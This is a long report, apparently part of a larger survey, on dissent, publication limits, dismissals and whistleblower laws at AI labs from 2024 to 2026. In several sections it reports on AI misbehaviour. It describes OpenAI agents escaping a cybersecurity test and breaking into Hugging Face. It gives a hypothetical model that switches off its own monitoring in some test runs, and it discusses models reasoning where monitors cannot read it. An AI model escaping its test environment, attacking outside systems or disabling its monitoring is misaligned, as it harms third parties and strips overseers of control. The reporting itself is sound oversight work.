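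The complaint was legally more serious than the argument about non-disparagement. US rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Even if both were true, an employee who read in her contract that she needed permission might never look up the policy and learn that she didn't. The complaint's reach was also limited because the SEC protects investors. The agency could make OpenAI let its staff report misleading statements made to shareholders, but it had no general power to protect someone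 who thought a model was dangerous.

### Miles Brundage and the limits on publishing

More safety staff left that summer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August nearly half of the people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. He was a critic of the company and the count was his own, and people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, but there were too many departures to blame on a few personal quarrels.

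Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He also said he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to write about all the subjects he considered important.

Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he said the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also thought it was difficult to be impartial about an organization while working for it, and that readers would trust his research more if he were independent. OpenAI supported his decision to leave and offered him funding and early access to its models.

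Brundage's account is credible partly because it is so mild. He was leaving on good terms and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the restrictions, though he had some reason to play them down. Such restrictions can change what gets published even if nobody rejects a particular paper, because researchers learn which subjects take six months to approve and may stop proposing them. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left and reassigned its members, but Campbell, a former member, testified that about half of them left the company instead.

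## Publication limits, departures and whistleblower laws, 2025 to 2026

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 partly because he found it hard to publish there. In 2025, scientists at Google DeepMind and economists at OpenAI made similar complaints. Over the next year, several employees resigned or lost their jobs after objecting to their company's actions, and legislators began writing laws to protect AI workers who report dangers.

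### Google DeepMind's release rules

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's seven sources were all current or former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and the company could hold certain papers for six months, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarized.

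Google had a good reason to keep some of its methods secret. Its researchers had invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, but the company was slow to make money from it. If a paper describes a better way to train a model, a six-month delay protects Google's investment and does the public fairly little harm.

According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also held back papers that compared its Gemini models unfavorably with competitors. If the scientists' accounts are accurate, the company was probably avoiding bad news rather than protecting secrets. A rival would learn little from such a paper, because it could pay for access to Gemini and run the same tests, but customers would learn more, and some might buy a different model. If a comparison did contain a trade secret, DeepMind could have removed it and published the score.

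Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't want to look "hostile". Perhaps it feared that OpenAI's researchers would respond by publishing Gemini's faults. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab does publish security flaws, after giving the affected company time to fix them. This is normal practice in computer security, but it only justifies delaying publication.

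*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The critics were anonymous and the blocked papers are not public, so outsiders can't check whether some of the papers were simply weak.

One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some said they had left because of it. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI researchers, found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in summer 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Staff also told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the publication rules may explain only a small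 part of the decline.

### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired published the story that December. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that at least one other member of the economics team had also left. Anonymous sources said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred results such as its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

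OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff he didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to take responsibility for the effects of AI.

A forecast of unemployment probably isn't a trade secret, since it wouldn't help Google build a better model. But bad news about jobs could hurt OpenAI with customers, voters and legislators. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. This put OpenAI's economists under someone responsible for the company's reputation, but it doesn't prove that he changed a result. Kwon's memo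 can also be read innocently, to mean that OpenAI should offer remedies along with its warnings. Even so, findings could then be held back until somebody thinks of a remedy.

A company that does publicize bad news may not get much credit for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators.

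In 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to apply for its support. It is harder for the company to edit their conclusions than those of its own staff, which is an improvement if the money comes without publication review. But OpenAI chooses the projects, partly by how well they fit its priorities, so it could still favor economists whose questions suit it.

### The subpoenas and an employee who objected

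In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents, at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, and OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Goldman (2025) describes these events in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

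OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. The question was fair because Musk owned a rival lab. Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it.

But OpenAI asked for much more information than it needed to find out who was paying. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money. He said OpenAI instead demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. An OpenAI employee who heard about this would have a new reason not to talk to a watchdog. The Decoder reported that Johnston suspected the company wanted to bury his group in paperwork while state officials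 decided whether to approve the restructuring. That is a guess about OpenAI's motive, but such a demand burdens a tiny organization either way.

OpenAI also had an interest in SB 53. While legislators were negotiating the bill, it had urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a European code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest developers from important parts of the law.

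Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas on October 10. In 2024 he had opposed part of the "Right to Warn" letter because he thought leaks would destroy trust inside the company. Now he wrote that speaking out was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he didn't want the company to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #15*.

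Four months later OpenAI closed Achiam's team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam stayed on as "chief futurist" and said the new job served the same mission, according to Panda (2026) in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, which counts against reading the timing as retaliation. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described the team's purpose as explaining the company's mission to the public and to employees, so closing it probably reduced safety research less than ending the Superalignment team had.

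Achiam kept his job after criticizing his employer in front of a large audience, which counts in OpenAI's favor. But he was senior and sided with the company against Musk. A junior employee might mainly notice that even he had thought his career was at risk.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan, and the company dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement to The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

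OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being also unanimously opposed Adult Mode, and one member feared it could become a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

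OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had struggled to stop the model from producing illegal scenarios, and that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little revenue. The investors may have mattered most, but the company did give up a product that its staff and advisers had called dangerous.

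This suggests Beiermeister was right about the feature, but it isn't evidence of how she treated her colleague. It would help to know whether he complained before or after she raised her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against executives who supported its plans. Sayidali and colleagues present her dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing, which assumes she was dismissed for her objections, the point in dispute. Their stronger point is that employees who can't tell why a critic lost her job may decide to keep quiet.

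Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that a former engineer sued Musk's company xAI in California in June 2026. He claimed that xAI had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok. His complaint gives only his side, but the case may produce better evidence because a lawsuit can force an employer to hand over internal records.

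### Resignations

Other critics left by choice. In January 2025 Adler explained publicly why he had left OpenAI and called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In February 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of each other, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

The best-known of those who left had different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company, but he didn't name a decision he thought was wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in a New York Times essay that people had told the chatbot their most private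 worries, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit them. OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them from influencing answers, and not share conversations with advertisers.

Neither Hitzig nor Sharma publicly accused their employer of silencing them, and both explained their reasons as soon as they left, which people who signed OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 could hardly have done. The two resignations are better evidence of disagreement than of suppression. Hitzig's objection was specific enough for OpenAI to answer, while Sharma's was so general that Anthropic could have agreed with most of it without changing anything.

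### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish its safety plans and regular reports on risk.

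Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors went ahead. If one careful lab stops, the less careful ones will build the most powerful models and have more influence over what comes next. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Helen Toner and her co-authors had argued that a promise is believable when keeping it requires a sacrifice, but under the new policy Anthropic would pause only when it would sacrifice little by doing so. Anthropic also had a growing business to protect.

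Little is publicly known about how Anthropic's staff argued over the change. Sharma left about two weeks before it took effect but didn't give it as a reason. Some people joined the company because of promises like this one, so it would be surprising if nobody objected. They may have objected privately and lost, or Kaplan's argument may have persuaded them.

An employee who wanted to delay a model could once have cited a written rule, but she would now have to persuade managers that the company was far enough ahead to delay it. The change may also weaken her legal position, because California's new law lets her report her employer for breaking its own published safety rules, and fewer decisions would break a looser rule.

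### Why ordinary whistleblower laws miss AI dangers

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. They work reasonably well for fraud or toxic waste dumping, which are already illegal, but badly for a new technology, because legislators usually write the rules after something has gone wrong.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Suppose an employee had noticed beforehand that the test environment was too weak and told a government agency. It is unclear whether any statute would have protected her, because she would have been reporting poor engineering, which is usually legal.

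The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already sets a better standard. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Sayidali and her co-authors name New York as the exception among the states, because its protection for private workers isn't limited to reports of violations.

California, Congress and the European Union have each tried to close the gap for AI.

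| | Who it covers | Which reports | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees if the employee wins |
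| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in November 2026 | Current and former employees and, on most readings, contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | A complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Compensation and interim protection under each country's law |

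### A contractor reports a failed test

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed tester in San Francisco has a six-month contract with a large frontier lab at $10,000 a month. The lab has published a rule that it won't release a model that switches off its own monitoring in more than 1% of test runs. She finds that the new model does this in 6 of 200 runs, or 3%. Her manager thanks her and keeps the launch date. She reports the result to a federal agency, and the lab ends her contract after two months.

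SB 53 wouldn't protect her, because she isn't an employee. A court might decide that she was one if the lab controlled her work closely enough, but she would have to pay a lawyer to argue the case. An employee who ran the same test would have a good claim. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the employee could report a planned launch as a violation of the act if she reasonably believed it would break the 1% rule. To shift the burden of proof to the lab, she would only have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal.

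Without the published rule, even the employee would struggle. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who sees a monitoring failure in 3% of runs can't easily estimate how many people it might kill. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the threshold as much too high, but they don't mention that the law also protects employees who report violations, so it is somewhat better than they suggest.

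Earlier drafts of SB 53 had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and the contractor was excluded only late in the process. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a little strong, since the employee in this example gains a real protection. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about them. The exclusion still matters because outside testers often see the same failures as employees and are easier to dismiss.

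The federal bill would probably help the contractor. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among the people the bill covers, but Sayidali and her co-authors imply that only a later version covers them. If the bill covers her, she will need a reasonable belief that the lab failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, and her manager's decision to keep the launch date is good evidence for that. She won't need to point to a published rule or a likely death toll. She lost four months of work, worth $40,000, so double back pay could bring her $80,000 if a court counted her fees as pay. According to Legal 500, she would have six years to file a claim.

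Companies could object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague when experts disagree about what is dangerous. A researcher who expects AGI to kill everyone might consider every launch a danger. The word "specific" should exclude most such claims, and Sayidali and her co-authors point out that courts have applied the standard for decades. Those cases involved government employees, though, and a judge may find it harder to assess a strange result in an AI test than an unsafe bridge.

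Some supporters of whistleblowers may think the bill offers too little. Legal 500 notes that, unlike the SEC's program, it has no financial reward for reporting. Double back pay would mean a lot to the contractor but not to someone with nearly $2 million in equity at stake, as Daniel Kokotajlo had.

European law would protect the contractor better than California law does. If she had done the same work in Dublin and reported the test to the EU's AI Office, her self-employment wouldn't matter. Once she showed that she had made a protected report and then lost her contract, the lab would have to prove that it had ended the contract for another reason. But the directive protects reports of breaches rather than dangers, so she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the lab was breaking the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic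 risks. That duty is broad enough to make her case plausible. If the lab could show that a second monitoring system caught all six failures, there might be no breach, but she wouldn't lose protection for an honest mistake. Her compensation would depend on Irish law.

None of this helps the contractor in San Francisco until Congress acts. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November.

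The laws also protect reports only to certain audiences. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. NPR reported that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputed. SB 53 would not have protected a conversation with an outside safety group, even about a catastrophic risk.

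## Open dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to December 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records. Their report, published in late August, alarmed people inside and outside the labs.

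Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in an October letter to OpenAI that cited The New York Times. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Engineers who already know about an attack can more easily build a monitor that catches it, but the result still suggests that the two employees were right. Nobody seems to have silenced them, but the executives apparently gave the release schedule priority over their warning.

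### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. They wrote that the leading labs might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let a company check that a rival had stopped a training run.

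The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which let people sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed in a post quoted by thezvi that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

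Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. In 2024, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Signing is much safer when your boss has signed too, so the long list of names is good evidence that many employees were worried, but weaker evidence that they felt free to contradict their managers.

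The signatories also disagreed about what they were signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Joshua Achiam said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

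OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Encode, the small nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, was one of the letter's organizers.

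The companies gave up very little by endorsing the letter. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but an international agreement would slow the rivals too, so the companies could sincerely want one and also benefit from it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reported that Silicon Valley had been split since the Hugging Face breach, with one faction campaigning for open models that anyone can download. That faction had less to gain than the companies from a pacing agreement, which might restrict those models.

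### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken him. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

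He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He wanted the American labs to agree on a pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

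Coxon also rejected the theory that warnings of extinction are a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press than they used in private. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check this. But he had less reason to advertise the technology than the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement. He was leaving, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

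Two people still at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He considered the risk from existing models low. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, said that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was speaking for himself, not for the company.

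Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Both men also had a stake in the subject, because the lack of a reliable way to align AI makes their research look more important. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few companies in that position would want senior staff to say openly that their product might kill everyone. Nothing suggests that Anthropic punished either of them.

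paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the number of views of Coxon's thread at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had received. A view on X can mean only that a post crossed someone's screen. Still, Anthropic could hardly have ignored it.

### Amodei's essay

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries, and he unilaterally committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. He also said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators more access.

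This was a much friendlier response than most critics get from a chief executive. paddo observed that if Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger and still planned to keep building, they disagreed about what a careful person should do when others won't stop, rather than about the facts. Coxon asked researchers whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to carry on. Anthropic had long held that leaving the race would give more influence to less careful labs.

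Anthropic's staff were therefore free to say something their chief executive largely believed. The company would face a harder test of its tolerance if a senior employee publicly demanded that it cancel a particular model about to earn a lot of money.

Amodei did follow up on the part he could do alone. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in a few categories, such as model architectures, that it thought were too likely to leak.

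### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He thought OpenAI's habit of developing quickly made serious failures more likely, and he wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Business Today. He agreed with others who had recently left that the companies weren't nearly careful enough, but doubted that new laws or specific rules would be sufficient.

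Robinson's argument conflicts with the long-held view of Yann LeCun and many engineers that people will learn to control AI by correcting the mistakes of weaker systems. The Hugging Face breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI learned from it and built better monitors, but it learned by letting its agents attack someone else's computers, which a regulator wouldn't accept as a way of testing a reactor.

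The executives' reply to the two employees who had asked for better monitoring is an example of what Robinson meant by culture. A rule requiring monitors might have helped, but someone would still have had to delay a test when the monitors weren't ready.

### What the three dismissed researchers were working on

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The fullest public account is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

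All three cared about the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that recent reasoning models write out before they answer. People can read these steps to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In a 2025 paper, Balesni and Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, urged companies to keep the steps readable. They were the lead authors, and Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from several labs. The researchers feared that companies would switch to designs in which models do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Such designs might make models more capable, so if only one company gave them up, it could fall behind.

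In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to jointly avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

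Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

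Wang had helped start the "Pacing the Frontier" campaign. According to the three researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing".

### The leak investigation

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". He also said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

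Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

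| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

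Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI also cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak called a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. All three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, as KJZZ reported. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account. OpenAI has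 not publicly explained what it objected to in Wang's case.

OpenAI had ordinary reasons to be strict about leaks. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and even Anthropic kept its architectures from METR. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* noted that a man had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. The incident probably made OpenAI look harder at private messages.

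It also isn't clear that OpenAI's leaders disliked what the researchers were saying. Pachocki had publicly expressed the same worry about models that can't be monitored. And OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism before it dismissed Korbak, who had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The researchers' contact with outsiders may have mattered more than their opinions. An employee who criticizes the company on X reveals only his opinion, but one who talks regularly to an auditor could also reveal a trade secret or a safety problem that the company wants to hide.

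### What evidence is missing

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what information the three allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the public doesn't know who did. METR, which has since hired him, and Redwood both said they take confidentiality seriously.

Because the researchers used disappearing messages on Signal, OpenAI may not be able to prove they shared a secret if they did, and the researchers may have deleted the messages that would clear them if they didn't. Many people use the feature for everything, so turning it on isn't evidence of a leak, but an investigator could reasonably be suspicious.

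Seeing OpenAI's actual rules would help settle the dispute. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which suggests that the rules were unclear to at least some staff. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had a written policy against discussing work on Signal and the researchers had read it. Balesni's claim that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt should be easy to check.

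The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees. Investigators interviewed employees besides these three. If some of them also used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, and they had not been pushing for more outside oversight, OpenAI would have applied a double standard of the kind that usually indicates suppression. If OpenAI dismissed product engineers for the same thing, its explanation would be much more credible.

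OpenAI's account has been vague but hasn't changed much. From the beginning, the company cited mishandled information and misconduct beyond what the three had shared with an outside group. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. In 2024 it had at least told Leopold Aschenbrenner which document he had allegedly leaked, which, as thezvi remarked, made the dismissal look worse. OpenAI's lawyers may have drawn the same conclusion. thezvi also accepted that the company could have good legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

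Balesni himself wasn't sure about the motive. He first called the firing "pretextual", but later wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A firing on those grounds would still be unfair to the researchers, but it wouldn't be punishment for a safety concern.

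### The effect on colleagues and auditors

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three requests. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company would be unlikely to oppose any of them publicly.

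The researchers also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. These reports are secondhand and come from people with a grievance, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, so their safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether.

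This could weaken the new arrangements for evaluators, because an auditor can read documents and logs but usually relies on employees to say which ones matter. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) pointed out that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed the White House accord. In the accord, companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers and were arguing against self-regulation, and a promise to admit auditors doesn't mean that employees may tell them anything by any route. But if OpenAI wants its staff to cooperate with auditors, it needs to tell staff what is allowed.

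OpenAI later said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR was allowed to share. OpenAI didn't use the firings to end the relationship, as Balesni had feared it would, but it still limited what the public learned.

The twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

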